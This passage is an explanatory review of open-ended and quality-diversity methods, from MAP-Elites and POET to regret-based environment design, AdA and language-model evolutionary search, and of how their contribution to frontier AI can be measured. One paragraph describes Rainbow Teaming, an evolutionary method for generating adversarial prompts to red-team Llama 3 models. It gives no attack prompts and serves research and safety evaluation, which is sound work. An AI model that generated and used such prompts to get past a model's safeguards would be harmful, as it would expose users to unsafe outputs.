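# How much open-ended and quality-diversity methods have added to frontier AI capabilities, and to AI safety

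## What these methods are and how a contribution to frontier systems can be counted

Open-ended and quality-diversity methods are techniques in machine learning and evolutionary computation that search for many new and different solutions, tasks or environments, whereas ordinary optimisation seeks the best score on one preset target. The methods grew out of artificial-life research and evolutionary robotics, and researchers now often combine them with large language models. Some researchers expect them to drive general AI capabilities. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) states the strong form of this view in its title. Others use the same techniques to find failures in AI models so that developers can fix them. How much either group has added to frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time,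 with the tools that come with them) is a separate question, because a method can do well in a paper without ever being applied to such a system.

### The family of methods

Novelty search is the oldest of the relevant methods. It addresses a problem that arises when, for example, a robot in a maze is scored on its straight-line distance from the exit. If a dead end lies right beside the exit, pursuing a better score leads the robot into the dead end and keeps it there. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the score and rewarded only behaviour that differed from earlier behaviour. On their maze and two-legged walking tasks, this significantly outperformed search that pursued the objective. According to the survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), the algorithm stores past solutions and rewards a new one for having behaviour that is, on average, far from theirs.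 The method struggles when the space of possible behaviours is very large, because a robot can then keep finding new behaviours that are useless.

Quality-diversity search brings back the score and looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and that differ from one another in ways the user chooses. It stores these solutions in an archive, from which it draws its next starting points. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this kind. The user picks a performance measure and a few features, and divides the features into a grid. The algorithm generates some random solutions and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the solution there, measures the copy's features and performance, and stores the copy in the matching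 cell if that cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant.

Mouret and Clune illustrate this with robots of different heights and weights, where performance is speed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the grid has four cells, divided at 1 metre and 50 kilograms, and five candidates arrive in order.

| Candidate | Origin | Height | Weight | Speed | Cell | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
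| A | random | 0.6 m | 20 kg | 1.0 m/s | short, light | fills an empty cell |
| B | random | 1.5 m | 80 kg | 0.4 m/s | tall, heavy | fills an empty cell |
| C | random | 0.7 m | 25 kg | 0.8 m/s | short, light | loses to A |
| D | changed copy of B | 1.4 m | 45 kg | 0.7 m/s | tall, light | fills an empty cell |
| E | changed copy of D | 0.9 m | 40 kg | 1.3 m/s | short, light | replaces A |

The archive now holds B, D and E. The cell for short, heavy robots is empty, and it may stay so, either because no such robot can exist or because the search never finds one. A common summary number is the QD-score, which *GAE* (2026), a paper on evolving programs, defines as the sum of the performance of the solutions in all filled cells:

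$$\mathrm{QD}(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_{\text{filled cells } c} f(\mathcal{A}[c])$$

The total here is 1.3 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.4. If all scores are positive, the total can never fall, because a new entry replaces an old one only if it scores higher.

Advocates care about how the search reached E, the fastest robot, which descends from B, the slowest. A search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded B at once and had to reach E some other way. Researchers call solutions like B and D stepping stones. Mouret and Clune claim that MAP-Elites often finds a better single solution than ordinary search for this reason, although they labelled their paper a preliminary draft and said they would redo all its experiments. For programs, the features are usually cruder than height and weight. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine ranking algorithms, uses code length and how much a program's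 text differs from the rest of the population.

Automatic curricula apply a similar idea to training. The survey *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (2020) defines them as mechanisms that adapt the choice of learning situations to the learner's capabilities. Two common rules are to prefer tasks on which the learner's performance is changing fastest and to prefer those of intermediate difficulty. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses both rules as baselines. Unsupervised environment design (UED) also generates the training environments, often by looking for ones where the agent falls well short of the best achievable result.

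In evolutionary language-model search, a language model proposes changes to programs or prompts, an automatic test called the evaluator scores each result, and good results become starting points for the next round. The language model replaces the random mutations of older evolutionary algorithms with edits like those a programmer might make.

### What "open-ended" means

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. A system is open-ended for that observer if the things it produces, its artifacts, are both novel and learnable. Write the artifacts as $X_1, X_2, \dots$ and let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $X_T$ after seeing only the first $t$ artifacts. Novelty means

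$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If the observer stops learning at time $t$, there is always some later artifact that is harder to predict than the ones before it. Learnability means

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

For any given artifact, having seen more of the history makes it easier to predict.

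A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, nothing further is surprising in expectation. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer but fails the learnability condition, because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. The observer defines what counts as interesting by choosing an error measure, which determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting.

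Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version of this definition, in which the error only has to be unlikely to rise as the history grows. They also allow for a time horizon, as with AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from an automatic curriculum over a space of 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended with that horizon. A language model trained once on a fixed dataset does not qualify at all for any observer who can model the dataset.

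Not everyone accepts this definition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, adopt it but concede that no single definition covers everything people mean by the word. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, traces the disagreement to the fact that most definitions make researchers choose in advance which dimensions to measure, while an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions nobody foresaw. Still, unlike most alternatives, the definition of Hughes and colleagues makes "open-ended" a claim that an experiment could check, once researchers specify the observer.

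It also shows why an evolutionary search with a fixed evaluator is only partly open-ended. In one such search, the problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that the circles fit and returns the sum. Early on, the programs may surprise a mathematician, and the earlier ones may help her predict the later ones, so both conditions could hold. But the sum has a maximum, and near it the search has little left to select for. An archive delays this because other cells can still fill or improve, but the grid is finite too. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about an algorithm whose objective is to pass a Turing test, which need not produce anything new once it has passed.

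The part that stays fixed during the search is often the part that matters most. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, worked on an inequality from mathematical analysis for which a smaller bound is better. Under the usual formulation, every search method they tried improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the formulation by hand so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Rewriting the formulation improved the bound more than ten times as much as searching within the usual one. They call what current systems do a "confined form of open-endedness". POET, an older algorithm that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that walk them, is less confined because its problems change too. Hughes and colleagues argue that POET will still stall once its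 agents can handle every terrain that the encoding allows.

### Four routes into a frontier system

A method contributes most directly when it generates tasks, environments or examples and a developer trains a model on them. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) showed this on a small scale. It combined a code-writing language model with MAP-Elites to generate hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which designed a walking robot in a simulator, a domain the original model had never seen. The programs were then used to train a new model that could produce a suitable walker for a given terrain. The equivalent for a frontier system would be a company training its main model on tasks from such a generator.

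A method can also reduce the time or computing power needed for training or inference without changing what the model learns. Evolutionary search suits this well because running time is easy to measure and a small saving repeats every time the code runs. The leading example is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent sped up the training of the language model it runs on. These savings count as a capability contribution even when no benchmark score changes, because the developer can use the saved computing power for more training.

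Research tools are one step further removed from frontier systems. A search system may help a researcher find a better algorithm, test more hypotheses or design an agent's chain of model calls, but the frontier system improves only if somebody then builds the finding into it. A striking result in mathematics, for example, is evidence about the tool but does not establish its effect on the next model.

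The last route is the spread of ideas, where other people adopt a concept without using the original software. AlphaEvolve is an example of this too. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's program database draws on MAP-Elites and on evolutionary models with separate "islands" of candidates. This influence is very hard to quantify, though it is easy to document through citations.

A capability spillover occurs when a method, by any of these routes, improves the general capability of frontier systems or makes them faster or cheaper to build. Methods can contribute to safety by the same routes. For instance, generated attacks can become training data, and a search tool can help researchers find a model's weaknesses.

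### Counting a gain

To count a claimed gain, one needs to know who measured it and against what baseline, whether it reached a frontier system, and what would have happened without the method.

It matters who measured a contribution, because developers choose which problems, metrics and runs to publish, and outsiders often cannot repeat the measurement. A developer's figure can still be right, and for savings inside a company it may be the only one available.

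Many comparisons go wrong in their choice of baseline. A fair baseline gets the same language model, knowledge and budget as the method being tested. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary search system, on the circle-packing problem with two prompts. With the default prompt, which contains expert hints about where to put the circles, all three runs reached the best bound its developers had published. With a minimal prompt, one run out of three did. Three runs per prompt is a small sample, but it suggests that when two systems receive different prompts, the difference between their results may come mostly from the prompts.

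Where records exist, they usually show whether a gain reached a frontier system. Most experiments with curricula and environment design tested small agents in simulated worlds, and they show what a method can do in that setting. They are evidence only of the method's potential for frontier models until someone uses it on one.

The remaining question is a method's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened with the method and what would have happened without it. That difference depends on the comparison chosen. In an ablation, one removes a single component, such as the archive, and runs the system again. One can also replace the whole search with repeated sampling from the same language model at the same cost, or estimate what the company's engineers would have achieved by hand in the same months. Suppose a search makes a piece of code 20 percent faster than the version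 in use, and plain sampling from the same model would have made it 18 percent faster. The company gained 20 percent, and the evolutionary method contributed about two points of it.

Rainbow Teaming, a method that evolves a varied archive of adversarial prompts, is an example from safety. Samvelyan (2024), who co-developed it, writes in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that it was used to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Most methods in the literature have no reported use in a released and widely used family of models. But this report comes from one of the method's own developers, and his impact statement gives no figure for the improvement and no comparison with other red teaming (deliberate search for harmful behaviour) that Meta could have done instead. It is good evidence that the method was used, but gives little indication of how much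 it contributed.

### Why attribution is hard

Companies disclose little about their systems. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so Gideoni and colleagues could compare their baselines only with its published results, which came from an unknown and probably much larger budget. *ThetaEvolve* notes that the AlphaEvolve paper mentions MAP-Elites only briefly and gives no further details of the database. Outside researchers therefore experiment on open-source reconstructions such as OpenEvolve, and their findings about the archive's value may not hold for AlphaEvolve itself.

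Counting every gain labelled "open-ended" would credit open-endedness with a good deal of ordinary optimisation, because papers use the label in different senses. *CORAL* (2026) uses "open-ended discovery" for tasks where nobody knows the best solution but an evaluator scores every attempt, and *DeltaEvolve* (2026) uses "open-ended problems" similarly. Under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, both describe search towards a fixed measure, which is at most partly open-ended. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) applies "fully open-ended systems" to agents that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. That describes what an agent can change, but doesn't establish whether its products stay novel and learnable for anyone. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, which uses vision-language models to replicate a website where people bred images, still treats building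 credibly open-ended artificial systems as an unsolved problem.

The language model inside the search may contribute most of the result. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares language models as proposers. A model's performance on the problem without any search helped to predict the final result, but measures of how novel its proposals were did not, with coefficients close to zero. How often a model produced improvements during the search added predictive power, so skill at revising earlier attempts matters beyond first-try ability. Gideoni and colleagues also found evidence of the model's contribution. A simple procedure that shows the model a random handful of its earlier working programs, with no selection by score, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems.

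*CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, provides evidence on the other side. It compares two versions of MAP-Elites with a naive rule that keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and finds MAP-Elites "clearly necessary" for surpassing AlphaEvolve's results. The two findings are compatible, because an archive can improve an evolutionary search even when a much simpler procedure would do just as well. The *CodeEvolve* ablation changes one part of one pipeline, on problems its developers chose, while Gideoni and colleagues compare a whole pipeline with plain sampling.

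The people who use these methods also deserve part of the credit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other specialists who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent considerable effort over many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. They could not simply have left the judging to a language model. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), a case study with OpenEvolve, a model that graded the same program repeatedly gave scores across the whole possible range. Experts who spend months turning a vague question into a checkable one might have made progress with some other tool, and readers can rarely tell from the published result how much the experts contributed and how much the tool did.

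Finally, the standard way to isolate a method's contribution is to change one thing and run the system again, but this works worst on the most open-ended systems. Sheth and colleagues point out that in such systems a small change at the start affects everything that follows and mixes with the system's own randomness, so a rerun cannot easily isolate its effect. Many repeated runs would help, but few organisations could pay for them at the scale of a frontier model.

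## Experiments in simulated worlds: environment design and adaptive agents

Training a small neural network in a simple simulator takes little compute, so researchers studying environment design can rerun training with one part changed to isolate a method's contribution, which is rarely possible with frontier models. A typical experiment trains the same network several times by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), changing only the rule that picks the training tasks, and then tests each trained version on tasks not used in training.

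### From POET to regret

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) began this line of work. POET keeps a list of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and pairs each course with its own neural network. It repeatedly makes randomly changed copies of existing courses, trains each network on its own course, and tests networks on each other's courses, replacing a course's network if another does better. To filter out courses that are too hard or too easy, POET adds a new course only if a current network scores between 50 and 300 on it. It gives priority to the most novel candidates.

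To test whether this training on other courses mattered, Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained fresh networks directly on them with the same optimiser. A course counts as solved at 230 points. The best of five direct runs scored 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on the course with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because a walker loses 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. The comparison somewhat favours POET, since it had already solved the test courses, but it still shows that direct training fails on problems that the same optimiser can solve with help from other courses.

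POET needed 256 processor cores per run, and its limits of 50 and 300 points apply only to this walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a rule that would work in any environment. They started from the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning and left part of it open:

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S).$$

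Here $A$ is the set of actions, $O$ the observations, $S$ the states, $\mathcal{R}$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. $\mathcal{I}$ determines what the agent sees in each state, and $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next state. $\Theta$, the free parameters, is the new element. In a maze, one setting $\theta$ fixes the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point, and the result is called a level. A person supplies $\Theta$, and a UED method chooses which $\theta$ the agent trains on next.

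Two older rules do this badly. Domain randomisation draws $\theta$ at random, so in a grid world it scatters blocks about and almost never builds a corridor. Minimax training picks the level on which the agent scores lowest, and the easiest way to achieve that is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues proposed maximising regret instead. If $V^{\theta}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that level, then

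$$\text{Regret}(\theta, \pi) = V^{\theta}(\pi^*) - V^{\theta}(\pi).$$

Regret is zero in a maze with an unreachable goal, because even the best policy fails there, and close to zero in a maze the agent has mastered. The three rules correspond to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, Wald's maximin and Savage's minimax regret, which are old proposals in decision theory for choosing under ignorance.

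The difficulty is that nobody knows $\pi^*$. The algorithm of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, gets round this by training two agents on the same levels, the protagonist $P$ and an antagonist $A$, together with an adversary that builds the levels. It estimates regret as

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}(\theta) = \max_{\tau^A} U^{\theta}(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\big],$$

the antagonist's best attempt minus the protagonist's average attempt, where $U$ is the discounted reward of an attempt $\tau$. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

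In this example with invented scores, agents score higher for reaching the goal faster, and the estimate is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If the goal is walled off, both score 0, so the estimate is 0. In an empty room, the antagonist scores 0.95 and the protagonist 0.93, so the estimate is 0.02. In a short corridor with one turn, they score 0.8 and 0.1, so it is 0.7. In a long maze, the antagonist eventually reaches the goal and scores 0.5, but the protagonist never does and scores 0, so it is 0.5. The adversary gets the most reward from the short corridor, the easiest level that the protagonist cannot yet handle. Once the protagonist learns it, the adversary has to build something harder.

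Dennis and colleagues proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and adversary jointly respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist's policy minimizes its worst-case regret. If, in addition, rewards clearly separate success from failure and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the protagonist's policy will too. But they acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee these results in a real training run.

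PAIRED outperformed minimax training and domain randomisation on hard mazes, while all three methods did well on the simplest test levels. The agents trained in grids of blocks and were then tested on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. On a maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for minimax training and 0 percent for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded 18 percent of the time and the other agents never succeeded.

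### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train, because it places many blocks before it receives a single reward. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which came out slightly earlier than PAIRED, describes a method that needs no adversary and instead keeps a buffer of levels that the agent has already seen. Some of the time the agent gets a new random level, and otherwise the algorithm, PLR, draws one from the buffer with probability

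$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

$P_S$ gives more weight to levels with a high score for learning potential, and $P_C$ gives more weight to levels that have not been used recently, whose scores may be out of date. With $\rho = 0.3$, a level with $P_S = 0.6$ and $P_C = 0.1$ comes up 45 percent of the time. A long-unused level with a low score, with $P_S = 0.1$ and $P_C = 0.8$, still comes up 31 percent of the time.

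The score usually comes from the agent's own errors in predicting its reward. Positive value loss, a common version, averages the errors in which the agent did better than it predicted. Another, MaxMC, compares the agent's best result so far on the level with the result it currently predicts. Both are meant to estimate regret without a second agent.

The original PLR had no theoretical guarantee. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extended PAIRED's theory to PLR and showed how to modify PLR so that the equilibrium guarantee holds. In the modified version, Robust PLR, the agent plays new random levels only so the algorithm can score them, and it learns only from replayed levels.

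Generating levels at random remains a weakness, because a capable agent needs levels that rarely turn up by chance. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, which brought back POET's mutations. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small edits to it, such as adding or removing a wall, and puts the edited copy in the buffer if its estimated regret is high. The buffer works like the archive in a quality-diversity search, except that it holds problems rather than solutions.

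| Method | Source of new levels | What keeps a level in use | Agents produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | changed copies | a score within fixed limits, with priority for novelty | one specialist per course |
| PAIRED | a trained adversary | nothing, as it doesn't replay levels | one generalist |
| PLR | random draws | high estimated regret | one generalist |
| ACCEL | random draws and edited copies | high estimated regret | one generalist |

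In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than the training levels, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53 percent of the time and PLR's 25 percent, while the other methods failed. On the walker with eight terrain parameters, ACCEL reached about three quarters of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as PLR. In an ablation, editing levels helped, but for the walker, starting from simple levels mattered more. Some of the gain therefore came from an easy start that a designer could have arranged by hand.

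ACCEL ran on a single graphics processor and produced walker courses about as complex as POET's. It used less than 0.05 percent of POET's simulated experience according to the paper's introduction, or less than 0.5 percent according to its results section. But ACCEL's agents rarely succeeded on six extremely hard courses reconstructed from POET's published results, although nine of ten training runs produced an agent that solved at least one of the courses at least once in 100 attempts. POET's specialists had each trained on one fixed version of such a course, whereas ACCEL's generalists faced a new version every time.

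### Do the estimates measure regret?

Robust PLR and ACCEL rely on easily computed approximations of regret, which researchers assumed for several years were accurate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *No Regrets*, using JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot with a laser range-finder drives to a goal. They took the best agent PLR had trained there and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. For each level, they compared the regret scores with the agent's success rate and a measure called learnability.

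If $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent solves a level, its learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

The first factor, $p$, is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second, $1-p$, is the room for improvement. Their product is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, so it is highest where the agent is least consistent. If the only reward is for reaching the goal and we ignore discounting, the true regret on a solvable level is $1-p$.

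| Solve rate $p$ | Regret if the level is solvable | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

A level that the agent solves half the time scores more than five times as high as one it solves 95 percent of the time. A level it never solves scores zero, whether or not a solution exists. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to identify impossible levels, but it also won't prioritise a solvable level until the agent happens to succeed once.

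Rutherford and colleagues found that MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. By the formula above, regret on solvable levels falls as success rises, so MaxMC moved in the wrong direction. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels ranked alongside useful ones. As a result, the agents spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. The researchers suspect that the scores are unreliable because the agent, which sees only a small part of its surroundings, predicts its own rewards poorly.

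Their alternative, sampling for learnability, scores each level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's estimated solve rate. By default it tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of each training batch from those and half at random. The estimates can be wrong. An agent that truly solves a level 95 percent of the time will succeed in all of ten attempts with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$, and the level will then score zero. The method tolerates such errors because it needs only a rough ranking.

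It beat domain randomisation and PLR in all four domains Rutherford and colleagues tested, and ACCEL in every domain where they ran it. Much of the advantage was in robustness, which they measured by drawing 10,000 random solvable levels, finding those on which each agent did worst, and testing the agent on them again. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success over the full set but differed on the worst levels. With several robots, the existing UED methods did not beat training on random levels.

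These results support the theory of regret more than the estimates of it. When Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by $1-p$ and drew only from solvable ones, the agents did about as well as with learnability. When it wasn't known in advance which levels were solvable, the same score performed badly because it favoured impossible levels.

These results also cast some doubt on the earlier comparisons. In the 2022 experiments, ACCEL solved nearly all the human-designed test mazes and PLR solved less than 80 percent, but in the 2024 experiments most methods did about equally well on such mazes. The two teams used different code, and Rutherford and colleagues ran ACCEL with MaxMC instead of the original positive value loss. A margin that shrinks when another team reimplements both methods is weak evidence that the better method would help in a very different setting. Sampling for learnability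 also has limits, since it applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure and requires many extra attempts.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind ran the largest experiments of this kind between 2021 and 2023. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's three-dimensional simulator, in which a task combines a game, a physical world and other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended XLand to more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks and used it to train AdA, the agent that Hughes and colleagues classify as open-ended only for a limited time.

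The extension added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The simulator can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Its network weights stay fixed throughout, so any improvement from one trial to the next must come from what it remembers.

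The single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its Transformer, and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. A two-player version had 533 million parameters, and DeepMind believed it was the largest model trained from scratch with reinforcement learning at the time.

Most random tasks from the pool would have been too hard or too easy, so DeepMind tested two automatic curricula. One compared AdA's score on a candidate task with that of a player that does nothing, and admitted the task only if the scores met certain conditions. The other was a modified Robust PLR, which kept the tasks with the highest estimated regret. Agents trained with either curriculum strongly outperformed those trained on uniformly sampled tasks, both on first attempts and after practice, and needed less computing power to reach a given level. PLR did better,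 especially when the agent had many trials. The tasks also grew more complex over time, although neither curriculum selected tasks for complexity.

Other ablations showed how much else the result required:

- A plain recurrent network could not adapt to these tasks. Adding an attention mechanism to it recovered most of the Transformer's performance.
- Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger model.
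- Starting the agent by imitating an already trained one improved its final score, even when the comparison counted the experience spent on training the first agent.
- Larger models and longer memories helped most when the agent had more trials.

The curriculum experiment is a proper counterfactual test at a scale no academic group had matched in this line of work, but it doesn't show what share of the agent's performance came from the curriculum. The ablations used different configurations, and DeepMind warns against comparing results between them. DeepMind also trained each condition only once, citing the low variation it had seen between runs.

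DeepMind compared AdA with human players on 30 handwritten tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the humans' over the first few trials. This is the basis for the claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale. Differences in absolute scores are less informative, because the players complained of lag and the scores were scaled using the results of a version of AdA given extra training on the tasks. Humans solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is very rare in XLand. AdA solved some that humans could not, probably because those tasks demand precise control. The human timescale refers only to adaptation during the test, and AdA had already had more than a century of simulated play by then.

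The experiments tested AdA only inside XLand, not in another game, on a physical robot or on anything involving ordinary language. The 1,000 automatically generated test tasks and the hand-written ones use the same physics, objects and formal goal language as the training tasks. The results show that a curriculum helped an agent generalise across a huge family of related tasks, which is narrower than general ability.

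### UED since 2025

Recent work has kept most of the older methods. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still draw levels from a buffer by score and staleness, as PLR did in 2020. The range of things that the curriculum varies has changed more.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies the instruction along with the level. A typical instruction is to go to a ball and then to a red square, and a small state machine tracks which steps the agent has completed. If the instruction and the level are drawn independently at random, most pairs are impossible. For example, the agent may be told to open a red door in a level with no doors. With problems drawn this way, agents trained by domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems. Agents trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL did far better,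 and ACCEL did slightly better than Robust PLR on the hardest problems. A version of ACCEL that began with one room, one object and a one-step instruction performed comparably, so most of the useful complexity could come from ACCEL's edits.

This helps explain why random sampling was hard to beat in JaxNav but ineffective here. A curriculum can add more when a smaller share of random tasks is useful. The size of a reported gain therefore depends heavily on the task space the experiment's designer chose, because that determines how many random tasks are wasted.

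*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) aims to make UED work with a limited supply of training environments, since UED methods usually assume an unlimited one. A teacher network takes the student's scores on a fixed set of test levels and proposes the next training level. It is rewarded for the student's total improvement, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. The effect of each proposal is visible only after a full period of student training, so a generative model produces additional synthetic examples of how students develop. Li and colleagues report better results than ACCEL and PAIRED on a limited training budget in three small domains (a moon lander, the two-legged walker and mazes). Training the teacher is worthwhile only if it is used for many students, so the method suits a laboratory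 training many small agents better than a company training a few very large models.

The work that comes nearest to current frontier systems replaces mazes with research problems. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen, which generates tasks for language-model agents that try to invent machine-learning algorithms. A short configuration file plays the part of $\theta$. It states the field, the parts of the program that the agent may rewrite, the datasets it can experiment on, and the hidden datasets that will test its algorithm. For a field with $m$ rewritable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ software variants, the number of tasks is

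$$N = 6b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1).$$

The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two starting points. With one variant, two parts and two datasets there are 36 tasks, and the full generator offers around 100 billion. Goldie and colleagues used it to tune an agent's prompts and found that prompts tuned on more tasks worked better, including in fields left out of the tuning. They drew the tasks at random and left automatic curricula for later work, so the experiment supports using a wide variety of tasks but does not test choosing them by regret or learnability. It also changed only the agent's instructions, not the underlying language model.

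### Generated worlds and the direction of the gains

In XLand and the mazes, people wrote the simulator and chose its parameters by hand. Large generative models can now do part of this work. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that many recent methods, including EUREKA and OMNI-EPIC, rely on language models to write the code for new tasks. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates the interactive world itself from a text description, frame by frame, as a person or an agent moves through it. The possible levels then include anything the model can render from a description. However, such a world follows only the rules the model has learned, and it has no built-in reward, so something else has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

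DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent for three-dimensional games built around Google's Gemini model. According to DeepMind, SIMA 2 first learns from recordings of human players. It then practises in new games, where Gemini proposes tasks and scores each attempt, and this experience helps train the next version. DeepMind also placed the agent in worlds generated by Genie 3. This training process resembles an automatic curriculum, but it relies on a general-purpose model's judgement instead of the regret estimates used in PAIRED and PLR.

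In these systems, the agent gains capability mainly from the frontier model, which supplies knowledge of objects and instructions, writes or proposes the tasks, and marks the results. AdA, by contrast, had to learn everything from scratch in its simulator. To show that the frontier model also benefits, a developer would have to train it on the agent's experience and find that it improved on work outside the games. DeepMind presented SIMA 2 as a better agent and did not claim such an improvement for Gemini.

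The older experiments are still relevant to frontier training, within limits. They show that the choice of tasks can determine whether an agent learns at all, and that much of the benefit of choosing tasks well comes from removing those the agent always or never solves. This filtering transfers easily because it requires only a solve rate, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

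The size of the gains carries over much less well, because these methods are usually compared with uniform random sampling from a space that contains many useless tasks. A developer who already selects tasks by hand, or discards the hopeless ones, has less to gain. Testing thousands of candidate levels is also fast in a simulator that runs them in parallel, but the same procedure would need a lot of compute if a language model worked for an hour on each attempt. Rutherford and colleagues warn that random generation may rarely produce a valid level when the space is very large.

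None of the work described here reports training a frontier model with regret-based environment design. AdA comes closest because it was a large agent from a leading company, but it only played games in one simulator. Samvelyan applied ideas from UED to finding failures in trained agents and language models. A company could use these methods on its main model without publishing the fact, so their actual use is unknown. UED's documented contribution to frontier capabilities so far consists of ideas and small-scale evidence, with no measured gain in a frontier model.

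## Experiments in language-model training: generated tasks and self-play

When the learner is a language model, the tasks are questions whose answers a program can check, rather than mazes. Developers commonly train models on such questions with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. An automatic curriculum also chooses which questions the model sees. In the fullest version, a proposer writes the questions, a checker removes the broken ones, and a solver trains on those of suitable difficulty. The proposer is then rewarded for questions that were useful to the solver. The proposer and solver are often the same model with different prompts.

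### Choosing questions by learnability

Difficulty matters even more directly here than in the mazes, because popular training algorithms compare each attempt with the average attempt at the same question. Leaving out a scaling factor, an attempt with reward $r_i$ out of $K$ attempts enters the update with weight

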